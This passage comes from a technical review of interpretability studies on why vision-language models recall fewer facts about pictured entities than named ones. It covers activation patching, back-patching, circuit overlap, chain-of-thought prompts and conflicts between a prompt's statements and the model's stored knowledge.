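Cohen and colleagues focus on how many layers remain after the model identifies Robin Williams, whereas Venhoff and colleagues focus on which layers remain, because extra layers at the top may not make up for bypassing the early MLPs.

It is also possible that the image tokens hold the identity early but in a form that the early MLPs can't read. Venhoff and colleagues treat this as part of the same problem as lateness, but the two call for different remedies, because earlier recognition would fix only the lateness.

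| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | The model identifies the entity so late that little depth is left for recall | Earlier identification, more layers, or running some layers again |
| Bypassed MLPs | The early MLPs run before the identity is available | Supplying the identity, or these MLPs' usual outputs, in the early layers |
| Unreadable form | The image tokens hold the identity, but the early MLPs don't respond to it | Making the image tokens more like text, or supplying the MLPs' usual outputs |

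In the earlier results, LLaVA-1.5-13B's extra layers didn't reduce its relative loss. This is some evidence against the idea that the model runs out of layers, although the larger model may also identify the entity at a later layer. The LLaVA-MORE models did badly even on entities they could name from nearly unprocessed image tokens. For those entities, either the early MLPs couldn't read the identity at the image positions, or the identity reached the text tokens too late.

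Fan and colleagues infer that the greater length of image vectors lets image tokens pass through the shallow layers with little change. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so a long vector doesn't receive a proportionally larger update. If an MLP adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a hidden state, it turns a state of length 10 by 45 degrees but a state of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. An early MLP might therefore retrieve something about Williams at an image position but barely change the hidden state there. Text tokens change much faster than image tokens. Their similarity to their input embeddings often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, according to *LatentLens*.

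Wybitul and colleagues' synthesised images show words and pictures corresponding from layer 1, which seems to count against the idea that image tokens are in an unreadable form. But most of this evidence comes from Gemma 3 4B, and larger Gemma 3 models lost no accuracy when a picture replaced the name. If a model needs readable image tokens to keep its accuracy, we would expect early correspondence in the Gemma 3 family.

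Ashok and colleagues compared two runs of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, one with only the picture and one with the picture and the name. The last token's hidden states in the two runs were more similar when the model answered correctly from the picture than when it answered wrongly, and this difference grew with depth. They conclude that recall fails when the hidden state doesn't contain enough information to trigger it. But the last token's state increasingly encodes the answer, so two runs that lead to the same answer should end up similar regardless of why the model succeeded.

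### Inserting what the model retrieves for a name

Venhoff and colleagues tested the bypassed-MLP explanation by giving LLaVA the outputs that the early MLPs produce for a written name. They call the method heuristic patching because a photograph has no name tokens, so a rule has to choose which position to patch.

One of their examples is a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier with a question about which country it is in. Suppose the VLM answers "Chile", while its text backbone, given the name, correctly answers "Argentina". The method then has four steps:

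1. They run the backbone on the question with the glacier's name and save the MLP outputs at the name's tokens, for a chosen set of early layers.
2. They define a target that measures how far the VLM moves towards the backbone's answer. When the two models favour different next tokens, the target is the score of the backbone's token minus the score of the VLM's. When the next tokens are the same, as can happen with answers that begin alike, they compare the probabilities of the backbone's ten likeliest tokens.
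3. For every candidate position in the VLM's sequence, they estimate how much the target would rise if the saved outputs replaced the VLM's own MLP outputs from that position onward.
4. They insert the saved outputs at the position with the highest estimate, in all the chosen layers, and check whether the VLM now answers correctly.

The estimate in step 3 works like attribution patching but keeps its sign, so that it favours positions that would help. For a name of n tokens and a starting position p, it is

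s(p) = Σ_ℓ (1/n) Σ_k G(ℓ, p+k) · [M_text(ℓ, k) − M(ℓ, p+k)]

where k runs from 0 to n−1 and ℓ over the chosen layers. M_text is the backbone's saved MLP output, M is the VLM's own, and G is the gradient of the target with respect to M.

Venhoff and colleagues tested each of the three LLaVA models on 100 questions that its backbone had answered correctly but the VLM had not. Heuristic patching corrected 35 percent of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16 percent, and back-patching, which reuses the image's own later states, corrected 13 percent.

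### How much of the 35 percent comes from the method

The 19-point lead over random positions is too large to be chance. With 300 questions, and assuming the answers are independent, its 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points. The margin on the 3-point difference between random positions and back-patching is about 6 points, so that difference could be chance.

The way the method chooses positions makes its lead harder to interpret. The search looked for the position where the insertion would most raise the score of the first token of the backbone's answer, which was correct on every test question. The random baseline didn't use the answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from searching hundreds of positions with the right answer as the target, and the method couldn't be used on a question whose answer nobody knew. Repeating the search with the MLP outputs for a different glacier,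 but still targeting "Argentina", would show how much the search achieves without the right facts.

The random baseline still inserts what the backbone retrieved for the right entity, only at random positions, so it isn't a placebo either. It changed 16 percent of the answers to the right one, which suggests either that LLaVA can use this content wherever it appears or that any disturbance sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Inserting another entity's outputs at random positions would distinguish between these explanations.

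Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best for each model. With 100 questions, a result near 35 percent has a standard error of almost 5 points, so picking the highest of several could add a few points. The inflation is probably modest, because all three models peaked at similar ranges and did worse at larger ones. Venhoff and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the early MLPs matter most. But a larger range also overwrites more of the VLM's own MLP outputs, which could hurt performance regardless of where the facts are stored.

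Two other features of the design could make 35 percent too low. LLaVA's training changed the language model's weights, so the inserted outputs come from a slightly different network than the one receiving them. They are also inserted at an image or question token that has never held a name. Taking the outputs from the VLM itself, with the name supplied in text, would remove the mismatch between networks.

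The paper describes the result as the share of the accuracy gap that the method recovers, which is close but not exact. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 11-point gap, for example, could be the difference between 16 percent of questions that only the backbone gets right and 5 percent that only the VLM gets right. Correcting 35 percent of the first group would then add 5.6 points, about half the gap. But the insertion might also make some of the VLM's correct answers wrong, which the test couldn't measure because it included only questions the VLM had got wrong.

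Even with these reservations, the experiment gives good evidence that LLaVA lacks the early MLPs' outputs for a name and can use them. It shows less clearly why they are missing, because the inserted vectors already contain retrieved facts. They would help whether the model identified the glacier too late, its MLPs couldn't read the image tokens, or it had too few layers left for recall.

### Running the image through the same layers again

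Back-patching supplies no outside information. Biran and colleagues developed it for text questions such as the one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They ran the question once and saved the hidden state at one position after a later layer. In a second run, they put that state into the same position at an earlier layer and let the model continue:

h(i, ℓ_dst) ← h(i, ℓ_src), where ℓ_dst < ℓ_src

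If the saved state already encodes John Lennon, the layers after ℓ_dst can now process that identity, including layers that had run before the model identified the performer. This changes no parameters and doesn't require the experimenter to know the entity.

The success rates were 32 to 66 percent, depending on the model and the position. These are upper limits because they count only the best pair of layers for each question, and a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs. Biran and colleagues regard back-patching as a tool for analysis, not a practical way to answer questions, and expected written reasoning to work far better.

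For a pictured entity, experimenters copy the states at all the image positions into early layers. This could help by giving the model more layers to process them, or by giving the early layers image states that have come to resemble text. An improvement would therefore be consistent with the model having had too few layers or with the image states having been in a form it couldn't read.

### Separate circuits for pictures and words

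Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared how VLMs process the same task when it is presented as an image and as text, then applied back-patching to the models. They built five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of the object at a given position in a row, judging the mood of a scene, and recalling facts about people and landmarks. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B.

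For each task and form, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that could do most of the work. They replaced the activations of everything outside the set with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and measured the lead D of the right answer's score over the other answer's:

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

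D_full is the lead in the intact model, and D_none is the lead when they replace every component. They kept the smallest set of components that scored over 80 percent. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They then rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes and 1 is a perfect match.

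| Positions | Average overlap between image and text circuits |
|---|---|
| Image, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 |
| Question | 12% |
| Last token | 38% |
| All | 18% |

Components can have the same function even when the circuits overlap little. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the components at the question or the last token between circuits, the circuits kept most of their faithfulness. When they swapped the components that process the image or its text equivalent, faithfulness fell to the level of random components. The two forms of a task therefore differ mainly in how the model processes the content before the question.

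This complicates Venhoff and colleagues' result that recall in Gemma 3 12B happens at the same two sites for pictures and names. They scored whole attention and MLP blocks, whereas Nikankin and colleagues scored single heads and neurons. A picture and a name can both depend on the MLP in an early layer while using different neurons within it. So the shared site doesn't establish that a photograph of Robin Williams activates the same stored facts as his name.

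### Back-patching barely helps with facts

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens grew more similar to the tokens of the matching text through the layers, but mostly after the model had passed their information on. So they copied image states from the upper half of the network into the lower half, in windows of one, three or five layers, and kept the best setting for each model and task. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32 percent of the gap. On 3,000 general questions about photographs, gains were between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

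The average combines tasks with very different gains. Pixtral-12B gained 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, while gains on factual recall were much smaller. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from image | Points gained by back-patching | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 | 6% |
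| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 | 13% |

The task had 1,265 image questions, so Qwen2-VL-7B's gain at the best of hundreds of settings amounts to about four more correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions to check whether extra processing alone could explain their gains. Images usually benefited more, as expected if the gains come from making image tokens more like text. On factual recall, however, the text versions benefited more in over half of the layer combinations for Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

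Back-patching's failure to beat random positions in the LLaVA models therefore conflicts little with its success here. It corrected 13 percent of the answers in those models and closed 6 to 13 percent of the gap on the comparable task here, where it succeeded mostly on other tasks. The random-position baseline in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment was also unusually hard to beat, because it brought in facts from the text model, while back-patching used only what the VLM had computed.

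The procedures also differ in that Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best layers, whereas Venhoff and colleagues used a fixed set. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, Venhoff's group copied the image states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. The question's tokens can therefore read more developed image states from the start, but overwriting each layer's output erases whatever the MLPs in layers 1 to 11 would have added at the image positions. Normal processing resumes at layer 12 with the states from layer 16, so only layers 12 to 16 process the image a second time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the copied states entered at layers 13 to 23, above the early layers.

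A fairer test of the early MLPs would copy an image state from a late layer into the first layer only, so that every later layer could process it. Paraselli and colleagues ran this test on prompts that contradict a model's stored knowledge (covered in the next section), but not on ordinary recall in the LLaVA models.

Recognition failures may also limit the gains, because running the layers again can't recover an identity that the model never forms. Nikankin and colleagues gave all three models the same 1,265 image questions, so they must include people and landmarks that some of the models can't name. This probably explains why Gemma 3 12B has a 14-point gap on these questions and none in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark, which dropped entities that a model failed to name. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying entities may require better processing at the question's positions.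 That would fit with a picture's information being spread over hundreds of image tokens, none of which holds the whole identity as the last token of a name does.

### Writing the name before answering

A simpler way to supply the identity is to let the model write the name, which the early MLPs can then enrich like any other text. This should help under all three explanations.

Venhoff and colleagues tested it by repeating their benchmark with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for written reasoning before the answer. The table gives accuracy when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. The gap is the text score minus the image score, so a negative gap means the model did better with the image.

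| Model | From image, direct → reasoning | From text, direct → reasoning | Gap in points, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23% → 28% | 41% → 46% | 18 → 18 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 24% → 30% | 41% → 45% | 17 → 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% → 18% | 30% → 35% | 11 → 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% → 37% | 44% → 45% | 16 → 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% → 71% | 68% → 72% | 12 → 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36% → 48% | 41% → 45% | 5 → −3 |
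| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% → 43% | 30% → 35% | 2 → −8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53% → 56% | 49% → 52% | −4 → −4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 31% → 40% | 36% → 42% | 5 → 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71% → 77% | 75% → 79% | 4 → 2 |
| GPT-4o | 73% → 79% | 77% → 79% | 4 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% → 70% | 66% → 70% | 3 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 57% | 46% → 53% | 0 → −4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% → 46% | 40% → 41% | 0 → −5 |

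Reasoning helped more with pictures than with names in 11 of the 14 models. It nearly or completely closed the gap for both Pixtral models and halved it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It did not change the gap for LLaVA-MORE, and it widened the gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose image score fell by a point. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this drop to less structured responses. The prompt required a fixed format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer, which a small model from 2023 may not follow reliably.

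Qwen2.5-VL-7B was only 2 points behind its backbone when answering directly, but with reasoning it reached 43 percent against the backbone's 35, so reasoning did more than close the gap. Either something other than the identity arriving late must have limited the model, or reasoning gave it an advantage that the backbone didn't have.

The VLM's prompt required it to describe the picture, identify the entity, summarise what it knew about the entity and then answer, in three or four sentences of reasoning. The backbone's prompt required only the summary and the answer, in two or three sentences. Describing the picture can reveal clues to the answer, such as a building's architecture. Qwen2.5-VL's extensive multimodal training may also have taught it facts that the backbone never learned.

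The Gemma 3 models give a rough idea of how much the difference in prompts and the picture itself contribute. Each model produced both its text and image scores and had no gap to close, yet reasoning raised the image scores by 4 and 5 points more than the text scores. The difference was 8 points for Pixtral-12B and 10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If this extra gain is similar across models, around half of the apparent benefit for Pixtral and Qwen does not come from resolving the entity earlier. Giving each VLM the name in text, with the same reasoning prompt, would be a cleaner comparison.

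In their review of earlier work, Vo and colleagues describe naming the entity first as both a workable remedy and evidence that models recognise entities too late. It is better supported as a remedy, because most models do answer more accurately. Models with no gap also improve, so the improvement doesn't have to come from correcting late recognition.

Supplying the name also helps little when the model doesn't know the fact. *GraphSeer* (2026) describes a system that links a photograph to an entry in a database of facts, and measures this problem in Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The model named the entity in 35 and 47 percent of cases but answered only 6 and 11 percent of the questions correctly from the photograph. Writing the name into the question raised this to 8 and 14 percent. Adding written facts about the entity, excluding any from the relation being tested,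 raised it to 15 and 22 percent. For obscure facts like these, missing or weakly stored knowledge lowers accuracy more than replacing the name with a picture does.

### Training for earlier alignment

Venhoff and colleagues see native training and very large amounts of multimodal training as the only apparent ways to fix the problem inside the model, and both need far more computation than LLaVA's training did. Some methods from 2026 are designed to align pictures and text with less computation, but they address different problems.

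*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that ties image tokens to words for what they show. For example, a token that covers a cat should favour the word "cat" when the model's output layer decodes it. This keeps visual information from fading as image and text tokens mix. But "cat" names a category rather than an individual, and the penalty uses the output layer, which decodes late hidden states best. The penalty could therefore make image tokens easier to interpret at the end of the network without making a person's identity usable any earlier.

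*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) studies models that do worse when a written problem appears as an image of text, and uses self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, to narrow the gap. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, a small amount of this training reduced the gap by a factor of ten or more on the problems it covered. Training the vision encoder alone also helped substantially. But after training on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the text version of that benchmark fell from 78.4 to 72.2 percent.

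An image of text already contains any name the model needs, so closing this gap requires reading rather than recognising a face. The same approach could still be tried on entities by training a VLM to give the same answer from a photograph as it already gives from the name. Testing the model on people absent from the training data would show whether it had learned to connect faces with stored facts or had only memorised the answers.

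Min and colleagues tested a reward for mentioning recall clues, and it raised accuracy on factual questions. But the reward trains what a model writes while reasoning, not how early its layers identify the entity. Whether earlier alignment alone would improve recall about pictured individuals therefore remains untested.

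## When the prompt contradicts what the model knows about a pictured entity

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. This often happens when a program retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt, since some will be newer than the model and others will be wrong. If the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then asks where the tower is, the model can give its stored answer, "Paris", or the prompt's answer, "Tokyo". Paraselli and colleagues tested whether this choice depends on whether the question names the tower or shows a picture of it.

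To follow the prompt about a pictured tower, the model has to connect the picture with the name in the false statement. Recalling a fact from a picture doesn't require this step, so the test can reveal delays that ordinary factual questions don't.

### A bias that depends on the picture

Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* that VLMs tend to trust stored knowledge over contradicting evidence. The tendency was strongest when the evidence gave a pictured entity the wrong name. On open-ended questions with a wrong name, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its original answer 66 percent of the time and followed the evidence 20 percent. When the evidence changed a fact about the entity, such as a birth year, the model kept its answer 26 percent of the time and followed the evidence 62 percent. The benchmark had no matching questions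 that named the entity instead of picturing it, so it couldn't show whether the picture made a difference.

Paraselli and colleagues added that comparison. They expanded the benchmark from 149 celebrities to 476 and added buildings and artworks, for a total of 37,970 pairs of true and false facts. They began each prompt with a few short statements about one entity, one of which was false. They then told the model to use both these statements and its own knowledge, gave the entity as a name or a photograph, and asked for an answer of one to three words. In both versions, the statements included the entity's name.

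They kept a pair only if the model could name the entity from its picture and recall the true fact from both the name and the picture. This left 1,528 pairs for Gemma 3 12B and 1,942 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 4 and 5 percent of the total. A failure to recognise the entity or recall the fact therefore can't explain the results.

When asked where a building was, Gemma 3 12B kept its stored answer in 83 percent of cases if the building was pictured and 2 percent if it was named. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its stored answer in 52 percent of cases with a picture and 4 percent with a title. These figures come from 224 and 228 pairs, respectively. Each celebrity contributes two pairs, and if buildings and artworks do too, each figure covers only about 110 entities, but the gaps are still far too large to be chance.

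The gap was widest for celebrities' occupations, buildings' locations and artworks' artists, and small or absent for some other facts, such as birth years. Of the seven models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families, only Gemma 3 27B showed almost no gap. Size alone can't explain this, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a gap.

Nor do models simply give less weight to anything that arrives as an image. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, presented the contradicting evidence either as text or as an image of the same text. They compared how often models followed it:

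G = 100 · (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

G was positive for nine of 13 models on each of two datasets, so those models followed the evidence more often when it was an image. G was about 4 on both datasets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but negative for both LLaVA models. An image of a passage contains the entity's name, so the model has to read the name but not recognise a face or a building. The bias that Paraselli and colleagues found therefore seems to come from having to identify the entity.

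### Removing the MLPs at the entity's positions

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) reports that in text-only models, answers that ignore the prompt involve factual recall in the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, while answers that follow it depend on processing spread across the network. A false statement in the prompt might therefore change the answer partly by preventing those MLPs from retrieving the stored fact.

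Paraselli and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 8B, using the three kinds of fact with the widest gaps. They measured each model's preference with a margin between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

margin = log P(stored answer) − log P(prompt's answer)

P is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, which may be several tokens long. A positive margin means the stored answer is more likely than the prompt's answer. With natural logarithms, a margin of 2 means it is about 7.4 times as likely. The margin can show a change in the model's preference even when its answer stays the same.

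They first removed the MLP outputs at the entity's positions, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time. Removing the early outputs moved the margin strongly towards the prompt's answer when the entity was pictured, but had much less effect when it was named. We would expect this if the MLPs retrieve "Paris" from the picture of the tower but the false statement has already kept them from retrieving it from the name.

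However, as with the early site that Venhoff and colleagues found, these MLPs may help the model recognise the tower rather than retrieve facts about it. The prompt contains facts about only one entity, so a model that no longer recognises the tower can still answer "Tokyo", the only location mentioned.

### How masking separates two explanations

The false statement could also determine the model's answer even if the MLPs retrieve the stored answer as usual. Attention might copy "Tokyo" to the positions of the tower's name, where it outweighs the stored answer. To distinguish this from suppression of the MLPs, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the entity's positions to the false statement, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. Image tokens can normally attend to the statement too, because it comes before the entity.

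They ran this test in two ways. In the standard version, the MLPs at the entity's positions processed the hidden states that resulted from the masking. In the control version, they still masked attention but replaced the MLP outputs with those from the normal run, in which the entity could attend to the statement.

| What attention to the false statement does | Standard masking | Masking with the normal MLP outputs restored |
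|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the MLPs' recall | Margin moves towards the stored answer | Most of the movement disappears |
| Copies the prompt's answer to the entity | Margin moves towards the stored answer | The movement remains |

Suppose the margin is −3 in the normal run, 1 with standard masking, and −2 with masking when the MLP outputs are restored to their normal-run values. Masking raises the margin by four units in the first case but only one in the second, so the other three units must depend on changes in the MLP outputs.

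For named entities, the results supported suppression. Attention to the false statement in the early layers suppressed the MLPs' contribution to the stored answer, and masking that attention restored it. The effect of masking often peaked when the mask reached the middle layers, then fell slightly. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that late attention to the statement can sometimes support the stored answer, because MLPs may also retrieve true facts at the entity's name within the statement.

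For pictured entities, the MLPs' contribution depended much less on whether the image tokens could attend to the statement. Gemma 3 12B showed slight suppression for celebrities, which may be why its gap was smallest for them.

Gemma 3 27B is the one model that treats names and pictures alike. Masking moved its margin towards the stored answer for both, and removing the MLPs at the entity's positions had a much smaller effect than in the models with a gap. Suppression therefore seems to work for pictures in this model. This makes the explanation more convincing, although one exception isn't enough to establish what allows suppression.

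### Giving the image a head start

The masking test shows that the false statement hardly suppresses recall from a picture, but it doesn't show why. Paraselli and colleagues propose that the image tokens can be matched with the name in the statement only after the MLPs have already retrieved the stored fact.

The idea resembles a race that *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes in text-only models. One of their prompts said that Egypt's capital had been renamed from Cairo to Beirut, then asked about the capital. The model had to update its representation of "Egypt" before the question's tokens took information from that word. In Gemma 2 9B, blocking attention to the sentence about the new name lowered accuracy only when applied in roughly the first half of the layers, so any later update came too late to affect the answer.

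Paraselli and colleagues tested their version with back-patching. They copied the image states from a layer in the upper half of the network, in a run without the false statement, into the first layer of a run that included it. This let the developed image states attend to the statement from the start.

All three models gave the stored answer less often, at a rate near that for named entities. Gemma 3 12B reached that rate even with states from around the middle of the network, while Ministral 3 8B reached it only with later ones. This fits with earlier results. Nikankin and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's image tokens are quite similar to matching text through most of the network and least similar in the earliest layers.

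The result is more credible because it is consistent across source layers. Lepori and colleagues, like Biran and colleagues, counted the best pair of layers for each question. Here the destination was always the first layer, and the trend appeared for celebrities, buildings and artworks.

### Other readings of the back-patching result

The patched states might be harder for early MLPs to use, since these layers don't normally receive image states from the upper half of the network. They may therefore fail to retrieve "Paris" whether or not a false statement suppresses recall. When Nikankin and colleagues repeated back-patching several times, accuracy usually fell with each round. They attribute this to the hidden states becoming less like those the model was trained on. Their best setting for factual recall in Gemma 3 12B also copied states from around layer 34 into layer 20, far above the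 first layer.

Paraselli and colleagues checked for damage by counting answers that matched neither fact. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, these stayed near zero until the states came from the last layer. In Ministral 3 8B, they began to rise around layer 30, though the gap had already narrowed at layer 29. These results rule out a general breakdown, but a model that could no longer identify the tower could still answer "Tokyo" from the prompt, and the count would not detect this.

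Back-patching without any false statement in the prompt would test whether the model can still recall "Paris" from the patched states. Adding a statement about another building would test whether the model still recognises the tower, since it would then have to choose between two locations.

It is also puzzling that back-patching made the stored answer less common. If the MLPs at the image positions retrieve the stored fact, states copied from the upper half of an ordinary run should already encode it. Suppressing the early MLPs would stop them from adding "Paris" but wouldn't remove a "Paris" that was already there. Perhaps later layers can't extract the fact from states that were copied into an earlier layer, or perhaps the false statement overrides it by another route.

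Even if the match with the name explains the result, it is unclear whether the image states needed more processing or only a more text-like form. Lepori and colleagues addressed a related question with a frozen version of back-patching, which held the copied state fixed from its destination layer up to its source layer so that it received no additional processing there. The gains were about the same as with ordinary back-patching, so in their text task, having the right information available earlier mattered more than extra computation. Paraselli and colleagues describe no such control. It would also be harder to interpret in their experiment, because frozen image tokens couldn't take in the false statement, and the MLPs couldn't add the stored fact to them.

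### Writing the name doesn't close the gap

If the problem is that the model identifies the pictured entity too late, having it write the entity's name first should help. Paraselli and colleagues used a chain-of-thought prompt that required the name, a few sentences of reasoning and then the answer. The table gives the percentage of stored answers. The figures for direct answers were calculated from the published changes.

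| Model | Named, direct → reasoning | Pictured, direct → reasoning | Gap in points, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 → 15.3 | 35.6 → 42.6 | 24.1 → 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5 → 15.2 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 27.2 → 15.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 32.1 → 2.5 | 62.0 → 33.1 | 30.0 → 30.6 |

Only Gemma's gap narrowed, almost entirely because it kept more stored answers about named entities. Ministral followed the prompt much more often for both pictured and named entities, so its gap didn't change. In Venhoff and colleagues' recall benchmark, by contrast, reasoning helped most models more with pictures than with names.

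Paraselli and colleagues see the persistent gap as further evidence that the model fails to suppress its stored answer. That is possible, since writing the name doesn't erase what the MLPs have already retrieved at the image positions, so later tokens can still attend to it. But the gap is also hard to explain by lateness alone, because a written name gives the model another chance to connect the entity with the false statement.

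The test is hard to interpret because the model was instructed to weigh the prompt against its own knowledge, and the two worked examples were inconsistent. The answer in one rejected a false claim about Adobe, while the answer in the other accepted a false claim about Nintendo. With reasoning, the model may therefore have been choosing between the prompt and its own knowledge, which is a different process from the automatic suppression that the masking test measured.

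### Putting a picture in the false statement

The other prompt test changed the statement instead of the question. The prompt contained a photograph in place of a celebrity's name, with a claim such as that the person pictured was best known as a novelist. Paraselli and colleagues ran this test on celebrities and buildings, but not on artworks, because they didn't have several different images of each artwork.

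When the question then named the entity, all three models kept the stored answer more often than when the statement used the name. When the question showed the same photograph as the statement, they kept it less often, at close to the usual rate for names. Removing the early MLPs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B had a large effect for named entities, the reverse of the earlier pattern. In Ministral 3 8B, removing them had an effect for both named and pictured entities, so suppression may have been incomplete for both.

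These results show that suppression can occur even when the question contains a picture. It seems to depend on whether the entity appears in the same form in both places. Two identical photographs can match patch by patch before the model has identified anyone, just as two copies of "Eiffel Tower" can match as strings of tokens.

The benefit weakened when the statement and the question used different photographs of the same entity. If the model had recognised the person in both photographs before the MLPs retrieved the stored fact, the choice of photograph should have mattered little. The weaker effect suggests that the match depended more on visual similarity than on the person's identity. The original comparison between names and pictures therefore measures the advantage of an exact match as well as recognition speed, because the named version always offered an exact match. Using a nickname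 or a translated name in the statement would show how much this advantage contributes.

### Early enough for one computation, too late for another

Venhoff and colleagues had classed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as early resolvers based on their probes, yet in this test both models often kept the stored answer for pictured entities. This may be partly because the probes measured categories, not individuals. But the filter had already shown that each model could recall every tested fact from the picture, and removing the early MLPs at the image positions weakened those answers, so the information those MLPs needed must have been available fairly early.

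For suppression, the image tokens must also match the name in the statement, and attention must bring the false claim to the image positions, before the MLPs retrieve "Paris". The MLPs might also respond to visual features of the tower that don't yet resemble its name. This is plausible because Nikankin and colleagues found that models use largely different components for pictures and text. An identity can therefore form early enough for recall but too late, or in the wrong form, for the model to apply what the prompt says about that entity.
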